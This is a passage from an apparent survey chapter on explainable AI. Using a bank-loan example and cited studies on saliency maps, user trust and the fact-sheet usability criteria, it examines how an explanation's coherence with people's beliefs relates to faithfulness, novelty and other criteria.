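Rago and Martinez use "coherence" for agreement between a rule and the model. They calculate how often the model's decision matches the rule in the known cases the rule covers, and call the rule coherent with the model if this share reaches a chosen threshold. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, 150 applicants had more than three active loans and the bank refused 100 of them. If the model made those decisions, the rule "refuse anyone with more than three active loans" matches it in 67% of cases, so the rule is coherent at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.7. A rule that covers no known cases automatically counts as coherent, as "approve anyone with more than forty loans" would if no such person had ever applied. This meaning is much closer to faithfulness than to U7, and a rule about phones could satisfy it even if it surprised the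 bank's officers.

Nauta and colleagues distinguish external coherence, which is on their list, from **internal coherence**, which is agreement between an explanation's parts. An explanation lacks internal coherence if it first presents the applicant's low income as a reason for rejection and later counts the same income in the applicant's favour. Rago and Martinez have a similar requirement for sets of rules, called consistency, which forbids two rules from assigning incompatible outcomes to the same case. Checking for contradictions can also reveal disagreement with the model. If someone adds every known decision to the set as its own rule, any rule that gets one of those decisions wrong will contradict the rule added for it.

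Nauta and colleagues also count agreement between explanation methods as evidence of coherence. An evaluator who has no reference explanation can use the output of an established method instead. The bank could, for example, check whether LIME ranks the four features in the same order as Shapley values do. Agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods could make the same error, and the comparison doesn't check the explanation against anyone's beliefs about lending.

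Researchers who work on concept-based explanations often call a concept coherent if its examples resemble each other. Suppose a method presents twenty image patches as a network's concept of a beak. The concept is coherent if all twenty show beaks, and less so if some show branches. Nauta and colleagues treat this resemblance mainly as an aspect of how complex an explanation's features are, although they also link it to coherence.

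For a text explanation, coherence can simply mean that the sentences follow on from each other. "You have four active loans. Their repayments take up a third of your income. Another loan would leave you too little to live on." This would flow just as well if the decision had actually depended on the device. Nauta and colleagues treat fluency as part of an explanation's presentation. Keeping it separate is especially important for language models, which write fluently about almost anything. Nejadgholi and colleagues warn that prompted explanations from these models tend to be more plausible than strictly faithful.

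For counterfactual explanations, coherence has another meaning. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, calls a counterfactual coherent if it maps back onto the structure of the original data. An earlier method, applied to law students' records, often produced counterfactuals that did not. The records coded race as 0 or 1, but the method treated it as an ordinary number and suggested values such as −0.7.

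In a data set from the credit-scoring company FICO, the entry for months since the last missed payment can be an ordinary number or one of three codes. The code −7 can mean no missed payment, −8 no usable records, and −9 no credit bureau record at all. Although 7 and 8 months are close, −7 and −8 mean different things. Statisticians often handle this by splitting the entry into one variable for the number and an on/off switch for each code. A program searching for the nearest approved applicant could then turn on all the switches at once, a combination no applicant could have. Russell adds constraints that allow either a number or exactly one code, so that every counterfactual is a possible record.

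An explanation can describe a possible record and still contradict what people believe. Russell imagines an applicant who learns that their score would have been good if their last missed payment had been 7 months ago instead of 15. Both values are valid, but FICO requires that a more recent missed payment make a good decision less likely, and most borrowers would probably assume the same. The explanation is therefore coherent in Russell's sense but not in the sense of U7. Russell considers it valuable to the applicant because it is direct evidence that the model breaks a sensible rule, which gives them grounds to contest the decision.

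The uses also differ in whom an evaluator has to consult, and several of them require no information about what anyone believes.

| Use of "coherence" | What is compared | With what | Who must be consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact sheet (U7) | An explanation | One explainee's knowledge and beliefs | That explainee |
| U7's minimum | An explanation | Universal laws, such as the order of numbers | Nobody |
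| Co-12 definition | An explanation | Background knowledge, beliefs and general consensus | Users, experts or a community, depending on the reading |
| Internal coherence | Parts of an explanation | Each other | Nobody for plain contradictions, otherwise a reader |
| Agreement with the model | A rule | The model's decisions on known cases | Nobody, once someone has set the threshold |
| Agreement between methods | One method's explanation | Another method's explanation of the same prediction | Whoever chooses the method to trust |
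| Likeness among examples | Examples of a concept | Each other | People who label or judge the examples |
| Flow of a text | Sentences | The sentences around them | A reader, or a language model as a substitute |
| Valid counterfactuals | Suggested values | Values that the data allow | Someone who knows how the data are coded |

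## Coherence and faithfulness: when a convincing explanation is wrong

The bank could make its loan explanation more coherent for the officer by moving the device from first place to last. The new ranking would match the officer's list on all six pairs of features instead of three, but it would be false, because the device influenced the refusal most.

An explanation that matches the explainee's beliefs about the model will be faithful if those beliefs are right, but people often ask for an explanation because they don't know whether their beliefs are right.

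Coherence can be evidence of faithfulness. Suppose the bank thinks there is an 80% chance that its model ranks the four features as the officer expects and, independently, a 50% chance that its explanation method is faithful. If an unfaithful method picked one of the 24 possible rankings at random, it would rarely match the officer's, so a match would raise the chance that the method is faithful from 50% to 95%. But if an unfaithful method always produced the ranking that people expect, a match would lower the chance from 50% to 44%. The value of coherence as evidence therefore depends on how explanation methods fail, and some fail by producing plausible but wrong explanations.

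### Four cases

Dembinsky and colleagues classify the possibilities by whether the model is sound and whether the explanation method is sound. This table gives typical examples of each combination.

| Model | Explanation method | Example | How the heatmap looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | The network recognises a dog by its head, and the heatmap marks the head | As expected |
| Flawed | Sound | The network recognises wolves by the snow behind them, and the heatmap marks the snow | Surprising |
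| Sound | Flawed | The network judges age from the bones in an X-ray, and the heatmap marks a hospital tag | Surprising |
| Flawed | Flawed | The network recognises wolves by the snow, and the heatmap outlines the animal | As expected |

A viewer can see whether a heatmap is expected or surprising, but not which of two cases produced it. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that judging by appearance is right only when model and method are both sound. That seems slightly too pessimistic, since a viewer who sees the snow highlighted and blames the model is also right. But the same viewer would also blame the model that reads the bones correctly. The table is also a simplification, because a flawed method can mark the dog's head by luck.

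A heatmap of an X-ray can highlight a feature that the model does not use. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays and confirmed that some of them did not rely on a hospital tag. They then added the tag to the images and compared these networks' heatmaps with a map that marks only the tag. The four attribution methods scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for similarity, where 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate and two random images score far below 0.1. An engineer who trusted these heatmaps might have concluded that the networks relied on the tag and rejected a good model.

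In the best-known demonstration of LIME, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It labeled an animal a wolf whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow misclassified as a wolf and a wolf without snow misclassified as a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and twelve mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

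Here the incoherent explanation was the useful one. A coherence metric that used the animal's outline as its reference explanation would have given LIME a poor score even though its explanation was correct. However, the conditions made the problem easier to spot. All the students had taken a machine-learning course, snow is easy to see, and nearly half of them already suspected the snow after seeing the two mistakes.

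### Heatmaps that resemble edge detectors

An edge detector is a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model, so its output can't explain what a model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared this output with heatmaps from popular explanation methods and found some of them strikingly similar. An outline of a bird looks like a reasonable explanation of why a network classified a picture as a bird, regardless of how the network reached that answer.

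They proposed two tests that don't rely on appearance. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network has learned nothing about what makes something a picture of a bird, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

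Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that produces cleaner pictures, failed because its heatmaps barely changed as the researchers randomized the network's weights. Integrated gradients, another common method, gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers had been randomized, the signs of the scores had changed so much that their rank correlation with the original scores was about zero, but a viewer would have missed this because the bird was still visible.

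Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that part of this result comes from the choice of images. If a picture contains only a single digit, heatmaps of a random network and a trained one could both reasonably highlight the digit, and would look alike even if the method worked. Yona and Greenfeld made pictures from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. With guided backpropagation, the heatmap of the trained network marked only the espresso, while that of an untrained one marked both halves. Guided backpropagation therefore does respond to the model on some tasks.

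Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with an explanation method that ignores the model. Their objection probably means that the harshest reading of the 2018 tests is unfair to guided backpropagation, but it also gives more reason to distrust visual inspection of heatmaps. In a picture with one central object, a heatmap on that object may look right whether the network is trained or random. Researchers have often used such pictures to show that their methods work.

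### Training a model until its explanations look right

If people prefer heatmaps that mark the expected region, a developer can train the model to produce them. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested whether a training method that moves heatmaps towards the expected region also makes them more faithful. They used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. Each patient had one of three types of tumour, which radiologists had outlined in the scans. The researchers trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, to identify the tumour type.

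The researchers trained one version in the ordinary way and the other with an added term that rewards consistency. For example, flipping a scan should also flip its GradCAM heatmap. The training never used the tumour outlines, so any better match with them was a by-product. The table gives averages over five splits of the patients.

| Measure | What it records | Ordinary training | With consistency term |
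|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of scans the network classifies correctly | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing Game | Share of heatmaps whose highest point lies in the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | Share of the heatmap's total weight inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion | Probability of the class as the top-ranked pixels return to a baseline image (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
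| Deletion | The same probability as the top-ranked pixels disappear (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF | Effect of removing whole regions in order of importance (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both measures of agreement with the radiologists improved. Of the three faithfulness metrics, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the typical variation between the five splits, so the study doesn't show that faithfulness fell. It also covers only one data set, one network and one random seed. It does show that better agreement with the radiologists doesn't predict better scores on the faithfulness metrics.

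The ordinary network classified about 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, yet the heatmap's highest point lay in the tumour only 7% of the time. Either GradCAM was misleading or the network was using something else in the scan. Akter and colleagues mention earlier work showing that the tumour type in this data set can be predicted without looking at the tumour, partly from how people selected the slices. A radiologist's outline is therefore good evidence of where the tumour is, but it may not show what the network uses.

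Researchers can get around this uncertainty by planting the shortcut themselves. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and made a coloured square, the type of background or an overall tint predict the correct label. Some of their training objectives pushed the heatmap directly towards the clothes. These increased the share of the heatmap on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer helped by at most 1.6 points. Training the network on images of the clothes alone raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This changed what the network could learn from, whereas the other objectives mostly changed the heatmap.

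In one setting, the coloured square matched the label 95% of the time. A combination of objectives made the network rely less on the square and moved the heatmaps onto the clothes. But the faithfulness scores fell, apparently because the heatmaps changed more than the network's reliance on the square did. The earlier heatmaps, which marked the square, could be highly faithful.

Faithfulness can also improve without a clear gain in coherence. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) trained networks to place images of the same class close together in their internal representation. Their heatmaps tended to be more faithful than those from ordinary training, but the comparison with human-drawn outlines of the objects was inconclusive.

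### The case for judging explanations by coherence

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, argue that faithfulness is the wrong condition for success. They note that explanation methods simplify what a model does, and they think that an explanation that is both completely faithful and readable is probably an unreasonable goal. People also accept explanations from each other without any guarantee of correctness. On this view, explainees want to generalise from an explanation and predict what the system will do in other cases. An explanation succeeds if it gives them a mental model that the system's further behaviour doesn't contradict, and faithfulness is useful for this but not necessary.

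They add that most measures of faithfulness are already searches for contradictions. A researcher who tests a surrogate on new inputs is looking for cases where it disagrees with the complex model, and one who asks people to predict the model's output is looking for cases where their understanding fails. If this is right, researchers who insist on faithfulness have no better access to the truth than those who look for coherence. A contradiction need not be a failure, because the explainee can revise the mental model and test it again.

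Jacovi and colleagues ask whether the explainee's beliefs after the explanation fit the system's behaviour, whereas the fact sheet starts from the explainee's prior beliefs. The false ranking that puts the device last matches the officer's prior beliefs perfectly, but the approval of the resubmitted application contradicts the ranking.

The premise that no readable explanation is complete is plausible for large networks, but it doesn't hold for a short decision tree, which people can read in full. Even where the premise holds, it doesn't make a false explanation as good as a true one. A ranking of four features leaves out nearly everything about the bank's model, but it is still either right or wrong about which feature came first.

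People also accept unproved explanations from each other, though in some settings they demand more. A US creditor, for example, has to give its actual reasons for refusing credit. Giving other reasons, however believable, would break that rule even if the applicant never found a contradiction.

Prediction is a reasonable aim for an officer who works with the model every day, but an auditor may need something else. Suppose everyone in the auditor's files with a high income applied from one kind of device and everyone else from another. "The model uses income" and "the model uses the device" would then predict the same decisions, and the auditor couldn't tell from those files which was right. Jacovi and colleagues could answer that the auditor should create an application that changes only one of the two. That is a good answer, but it means the explanation hasn't succeeded until somebody has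 run the right test.

So the argument depends mostly on how thoroughly people look for contradictions. Jacovi and colleagues describe an empirical budget for this search and leave its size to society and regulators. If a mistaken belief about the model gives a wrong prediction in one case in twenty, a person who checks ten random cases has a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong. They would need 59 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one contradiction. If only one case in a thousand exposes the mistake, they would need almost 3,000. People need far fewer cases if they choose them well, as the officer's single resubmission showed, but choosing well requires some idea of what might be wrong.

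The person checking therefore has to work out what their new understanding predicts, have access to the system, try cases that could prove them wrong, and change their mind when one does. Jacovi and colleagues themselves describe an obstacle, which is that people fill the gaps in explanations with assumptions. If a heatmap highlights "Mexican" in the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!", one reader may assume that the model reacts to the country and another to the kind of food. Either reader could mistake their assumption for part of the explanation, and would then have no particular reason to test it.

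### What people do with explanations

In a user study alongside their work on X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people find a flaw they haven't been told about. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on a planted signal, and the researchers warned randomly chosen participants about such signals.

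Without a warning, participants who saw only the predictions of a flawed classifier gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw one of three types of explanation gave it a 3, so the explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among participants who had received the warning, only those with a concept-based method rejected it, with a median of 2. The result may not hold for every method. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way of comparing methods and argues that some may be able to reveal unknown signals. On current evidence, though, the snow that the students spotted seems to have been an easy case.

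Other studies suggest that people like explanations that contain what they expected. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey with 148 responses that Zofia Frackowiak carried out for a master's thesis. Respondents indicated which parts of an animal's body matter most for recognising it. They also saw up to six explanations of a network's classification of a photograph and chose up to two as the best, without being told which methods produced them. ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with learned examples, received 1,045 points, compared with 763 and 643 for two other methods.

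In some cases, respondents' choices correlated with the features they expected to see. For instance, a preference for ProtoPNet correlated strongly with expecting stripes on tigers and zebras, and a preference for one of its rivals correlated strongly with expecting an elephant's trunk. Stefanowski reports strong correlations only for certain pairs and gives no coefficients, so it is hard to say how general the pattern is. Respondents had also named the features before the researchers compared them with their choices, and thinking about trunks may make anyone look for one. The survey measured which explanations people liked but did not measure whether those explanations were more or less faithful.

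*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) comes closer to separating coherence from faithfulness. Participants rated heatmaps over text that came either from people or from integrated gradients. They preferred the human heatmaps, but only when the language model's answer was correct. A person's highlighting shows what that person considers important, which need not be what the model used, so participants were apparently rewarding something other than faithfulness. The researchers noticed that, while preparing the study, they too had considered a machine's heatmap good when it highlighted the words they would have chosen. They call this explanation confirmation bias.

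The term "confirmation bias" has different meanings in this literature. In *HIVE* (2021), participants used visual explanations to judge a model's predictions, and tended to believe the predictions whether or not they were correct. The researchers call this confirmation bias too, but they had removed the class names so that prior knowledge would not affect the results. The study is good evidence that explanations make people more willing to accept predictions, but it provides little evidence about explanations that agree with existing beliefs.

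More recent experiments find the same willingness, with some variation between groups:

- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's prediction. Adding an explanation left accuracy at 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81.
- In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelling news articles became more confident after reading AI explanations, even when the AI's label differed from the reference label. In their comments, 35% expressed agreement with the AI's reasoning and 8% strong disagreement.
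- *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at people whose first choice was right and who then saw a wrong suggestion. Those with experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 32.3% of the time, and those without it 40.2%. But the experienced group was also slightly less willing to switch when the AI was right.
- *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked participants how well they knew each problem. Among people who thought they might solve it with more time, a summary of the model's reasoning was the most harmful type of explanation. This was not so among people who already knew how to solve it.

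The last result is consistent with a concern in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which reviews evidence that people often find a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer is wrong. Someone who knows the answer can check the conclusion directly, but someone with partial knowledge can only judge whether the reasoning sounds familiar.

None of these experiments randomly gave people explanations that agreed or disagreed with their prior beliefs while keeping everything else the same. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) makes a prediction that such an experiment could test, which is that counsellors who adjust an algorithm's risk scores will be more confident in an adjustment when the features in the explanation overlap with the causes they already believe in. For the bank, researchers could record each officer's ranking of the features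 and then show either a matching or a conflicting explanation of the same decision. Half of each group would need to see a faithful explanation and half an unfaithful one. Otherwise, higher acceptance of matching explanations could mean that officers were recognising faithful ones. Without such a test, it is likely but not established that agreement with prior beliefs causes people to accept false explanations.

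### When coherence is a merit

Coherence makes an explanation better once there is separate evidence that the explanation is faithful. For example, mentioning the link between devices and income would not change the bank's scores, but it would make the surprising score easier for the officer to understand and question.

Expectations also help people find flaws in a model, provided they investigate when an explanation doesn't match what they expected. An engineer who trusts the explanation method and sees snow highlighted can infer that the model relies on the snow. If the engineer doesn't yet trust the method, the next step is to test both the method and the model, for example by replacing the snow and checking whether the prediction changes.

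Coherence is dangerous as a criterion for choosing which explanation people see. A bank that compares several methods and keeps the one its officers find most convincing will tend to choose whichever method ranks the device last. The officers will then have fewer surprises to investigate, and the applicant, who sees only one decision, cannot easily discover the mistake.

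## The other usability criteria and their conflicts with coherence

Anyone using the fact sheet to choose an explanation has to weigh coherence against ten other usability criteria. Sokol and Flach recommend aiming for all eleven in every method, but they concede that many of the properties on the sheet are incompatible in practice.

### The ten criteria

The table applies each criterion to the refused loan.

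| Criterion | Requirement | Would satisfy it | Would violate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | The explanation is true of the model | Naming the device as the largest influence | Moving the device to last place |
| Completeness | The explanation holds beyond the case that prompted it | A rule about active loans that also fits other applicants | A reason that fits this applicant only |
| Contextfullness | The explainee can tell how far the explanation applies | Adding that the scores compare the applicant with one approved profile | Four scores with no comment |
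| Interactiveness | The explainee can steer the explanation | Letting the applicant ask what a higher income would have changed | A fixed letter |
| Actionability | The explainee can act on the explanation | "Pay off one of your loans before reapplying" | "We would have approved an older applicant" |
| Chronology | Recent events take precedence over older ones | Blaming the newest of three loans | Blaming the oldest |
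| Novelty | The explanation contains something the explainee did not expect | Telling the officer about the device | Telling the officer that existing loans count against applicants |
| Complexity | The difficulty suits the explainee | Telling the applicant that existing loans counted against them | Telling the applicant how the method averages over all orders of changes |
| Personalisation | The explanation takes account of what this explainee knows | Different explanations for the applicant and the auditor | The same text for both |
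| Parsimony | The explanation gives no more reasons than necessary | One change that would have led to approval | A list of forty features |

Soundness is the fact sheet's name for faithfulness. Complexity differs from parsimony because a one-line formula contains few reasons but may still be too hard for an applicant to understand. Chronology matters when several events explain a decision equally well. In Sokol and Flach's example, an applicant with three loans could get another by repaying any one of them, but people find the latest loan the most natural reason.

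The advice to "apply from another device" is very actionable, because most applicants could borrow a different phone more easily than they could repay a loan, but following it would not improve their ability to repay.

### Soundness, completeness and parsimony

These three criteria have obvious measures. For soundness, the bank can compare a surrogate's outputs with the model's and count the errors. For completeness, it can divide the number of cases an explanation applies to by the total number of cases. For parsimony, it can count the conditions in the explanation.

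In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, the bank refused 200. Of the 150 applicants with more than three active loans, it refused 100. Suppose that 60 of those 150 also earned less than €20,000, and that the bank refused all 60.

| Explanation | Conditions | Applications covered | Correct among those covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse anyone with more than three loans and approve everyone else | 1 | 100% | 85% |
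| Refuse anyone with more than three loans | 1 | 15% | 67% |
| Refuse anyone with more than three loans and an income below €20,000 | 2 | 6% | 100% |
| A decision tree that reproduces every decision | Perhaps 40 | 100% | 100% |

Adding the income condition removes the errors but cuts the coverage from 15% to 6%. Only the large tree does well on both errors and coverage, but few applicants would read it. The 85% in the top row is only 5 points better than a rule that approves everyone, which would match 80% of the decisions.

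*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong on at least one input. An explanation is simpler than the model if the shortest program that gives its outputs is shorter than the shortest one that gives the model's. If an explanation matched the model on every input, its program would also be a program for the model, so the explanation could not be simpler. This result alone doesn't establish how large the error must be, and it concerns explanations that stand in for the whole model. The rule with two conditions avoids the problem by making no claim about the other 940 applications, so it gives up completeness instead of soundness.

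*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes one practical response, which is to set a limit on one quality and then improve the other. The bank could require 95% agreement with its model and look for the smallest tree that achieves it, though someone would still have to justify the choice of 95%.

It isn't clear how much people value brevity. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) cites a study of house-price predictions in which longer explanations made it harder for people to simulate a model, but also work in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), ratings of feasibility, trustworthiness and completeness were good predictors of people's satisfaction, while complexity was relatively independent of it. *Human-centered explanation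 does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also reports inconsistent findings on properties that researchers widely consider human-friendly, such as selecting only some of the causes.

### Soundness against completeness

Sokol and Flach advise designers who must choose between soundness and completeness to prefer completeness, though they say this depends on the application. The advice comes from *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a study of a music recommender with 17 participants, none of whom had a background in computer science.

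The recommender first found artists by looking for people with similar tastes among about 200,000 listeners, then chose songs by those artists using 100 decision trees. Each participant listened to up to eight recommended songs with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why they thought the system had chosen it. The researchers varied soundness by explaining either the real trees or a simpler imitation of them, and completeness by changing how much of the system the explanations described.

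| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Other information that varied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the real trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, an overview of the process | Three of the four best mental-model scores, and the most trust |
| Medium | Medium | One tree imitating all 100 | 10 similar listeners, the system's certainty | Mostly among the lowest scores |
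| High | Low | A sample of the real trees | 5 similar listeners | Among the worst mental models |
| Low | High | A tree using a single feature | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, an overview of the process | Second-best average score, but the least trust |

The researchers scored each participant's mental model from 0 to 10 by subtracting the number of incorrect statements about the system from the number of correct ones. The best score was 8.4. Participants in the two groups with high completeness averaged 5.5 correct and 4.6 incorrect references to song features, compared with 4.3 correct and 6.3 incorrect in the other groups. High soundness had no similar benefit. Participants who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail 7.0 times on average, compared with 3.3 for the rest.

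This is thin evidence for a general rule. Each group had only four or five people, and Kulesza and colleagues call the study qualitative. Both groups with high completeness also received the overview of the process, which may account for much of the difference. Kulesza and colleagues also defined completeness as "the whole truth" about the system, whereas Sokol and Flach's fact sheet defines it as how well an explanation generalises to other cases. An overview of how a recommender works is different from a rule that covers more applicants, so the study gives a bank little reason to accept errors in exchange for coverage.

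The simplified models supplied only the explanations. Every group used the same recommender, so the groups differed in what people learned about the system, not in how well it worked. Miller's review, another source for the fact sheet, wrongly describes the simplified models as making less correct recommendations.

The study also bears somewhat on coherence. One participant who saw only the single-feature trees could not understand why the explanations kept mentioning loudness and never energy or anything else. This suspicion was correct, because the real trees used several features. But expectations also misled participants, who all assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had a full list of its inputs.

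Later experiments have been larger. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied soundness alone. They showed 200 people graphs of invented data, so nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject. Each graph had a highlighted region that supposedly determined a simulated AI's classification. The highlighting overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the classification of 20 more.

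Participants' predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% soundness than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so that difference may or may not matter to users. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some of those still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. Baer and colleagues also review three earlier experiments in which plainly incorrect explanations made people worse at tasks such as identifying birds. Their own experiment did not vary completeness, so it does not test the 2013 ranking.

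### Criteria that depend on the explainee

Most of the other criteria are harder to measure. A bank could mark by hand which features an applicant can change and which events are most recent, then count how often its explanations use them. It can check whether its system accepts questions, but that doesn't show whether the answers are useful. For contextfullness, Sokol and Flach suggest counting how many cases one explanation covers, but this is almost the same calculation as for completeness and doesn't show whether people understand an explanation's limits.

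Xuan, Small and colleagues, including Sokol, tested that understanding directly in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023). They showed 200 people four types of faithful explanation of medical predictions. For each type, participants judged one statement that the explanation could settle and one that it could not, for which the correct answer was "cannot infer". For example, a chart of each measurement's overall importance could not establish whether raising someone's insulin would raise their predicted risk.

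When the explanation could settle a statement, 85% of people answered correctly with a picture of how two features affected the prediction, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with a counterfactual and 50% with a description of the model. When it could not, people did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% of them recognised that they could not tell. People who read too much into an explanation were also more confident than those who saw its limits. An explanation can therefore be sound and easy to follow but still leave people with false beliefs, so even a simplified explanation should tell the applicant what it leaves out.

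Coherence, novelty and complexity all require information about the explainee. For example, the bank cannot choose the right level of difficulty without knowing whether the officer understands attributions. Personalisation supplies this information. Sokol and Flach call personalisation and these three criteria the most difficult to satisfy. Parsimony also partly depends on personalisation, since one way to shorten an explanation is to leave out what the explainee already knows.

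Sokol and Flach suggest preparing explanations at several levels of complexity and choosing among them according to the person's mental model. A bank can leave part of this choice to applicants by letting them ask for a simpler version.

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) is more specific about what such a model should contain. It proposes that people assume an AI shares their beliefs, compare its explanation with the one they would have given for the same decision, and revise their beliefs about the AI according to how similar the two are. If so, the bank needs roughly the officer's ranking of the four features to judge coherence and novelty. It would need more to judge complexity, which also depends on what the person wants to do. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes knowing that something is so from knowing how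 to do something, and notes that people do not always want an explanation that leads to deep understanding. An applicant may only want to know how to get the next application approved, while the auditor needs to know why the model uses the device at all.

The number of steps in a calculation is also a poor guide to how difficult people will find it. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people social media feeds ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining the algorithm. The participants then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They did best when the algorithm followed a concept they knew, when that concept formed a single idea, and when the algorithm applied it as they would have. If any of these conditions failed, their accuracy was close to chance. Some algorithms that used large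 language models met all three conditions, while some that only counted words did not. The last condition resembles coherence, but it applies to the algorithm's behaviour rather than to an explanation. A bank might therefore make its decisions easier to predict by changing the model, in cases where better explanations would not help.

### Coherence against novelty

An explanation that only repeats what the officer already believes is perfectly coherent but teaches the officer nothing. The true ranking differs from the officer's list on three pairs of features, all involving the device, and these differences are what the officer could learn. If the bank scored coherence as the share of pairs that match and novelty as the share that don't, raising one score would lower the other by the same amount.

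Novelty has to reduce coherence only when the new information contradicts something the explainee already believes. The officer may never have thought about whether phones reveal anything about income, so learning that they do adds a belief without contradicting one. Sokol and Flach also count rare feature values as novel. An applicant with eleven active loans would be surprising, but refusing the application would fit everything the officer believes about lending.

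Contradictions of this kind can be harmful. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union. At six job centres, 156 counsellors used a model that predicted whether a newly unemployed person would still be out of work a year later. Counsellors at three of the centres also saw six features that had influenced the prediction. Counsellors could accept or replace the model's assessment, and the researchers later compared the decisions with what happened to each person.

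Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature that conflicted with their beliefs. Wan and colleagues think the conflict drew attention to that feature and away from others that mattered. The study covered only six centres, so differences between them could explain part of the result. Still, it suggests that an accurate but surprising explanation may not improve a decision. Hiding the feature would have made the explanation less informative and prevented anyone from questioning the model's use of it. It may be better to explain why the model uses the feature.

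### Correcting a false belief

According to the fact sheet, an explanation should fit the explainee's mental model only as long as that model is correct. This condition could resolve the conflict, because contradicting a false belief would not count against an explanation.

How well this works depends on what the beliefs are about. If the officer's list is a belief about which inputs the model uses, the proviso removes the three pairs the officer got wrong. The true ranking then matches all three remaining pairs and is fully coherent. But a true statement about the model cannot contradict a correct belief about it, so any sound explanation would be fully coherent for every recipient, and coherence would add nothing to soundness.

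The proviso is more useful for beliefs about the domain. The belief that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf is correct, so a sound heatmap that marks the snow would still count as incoherent. The study of German online shoppers suggests that a customer's phone is related to default, at least for those customers, so an explanation that names the device can contradict an officer's belief that phones are irrelevant without counting as incoherent. But a bank often builds a model because it doesn't know which beliefs about borrowers are true.

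Another solution is to judge agreement after the explanation instead of before it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) does this for AI systems that plan a series of actions, treating an explanation as a set of changes to the person's mental model. The explanation is complete if, according to the updated model, no other plan would be better than the AI's. It should also be short, and a stricter condition requires that nothing the person learns later about the remaining differences between their model and the AI's can undo its effect. In the loan example, judging agreement afterwards would mean mentioning the link between devices and income, then checking whether the officer would now expect a refusal.

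On this account, the purpose of an explanation is to correct a false belief. The bank would still have to check soundness separately, because a false statement that the applicant had eleven active loans would make the refusal just as unsurprising.

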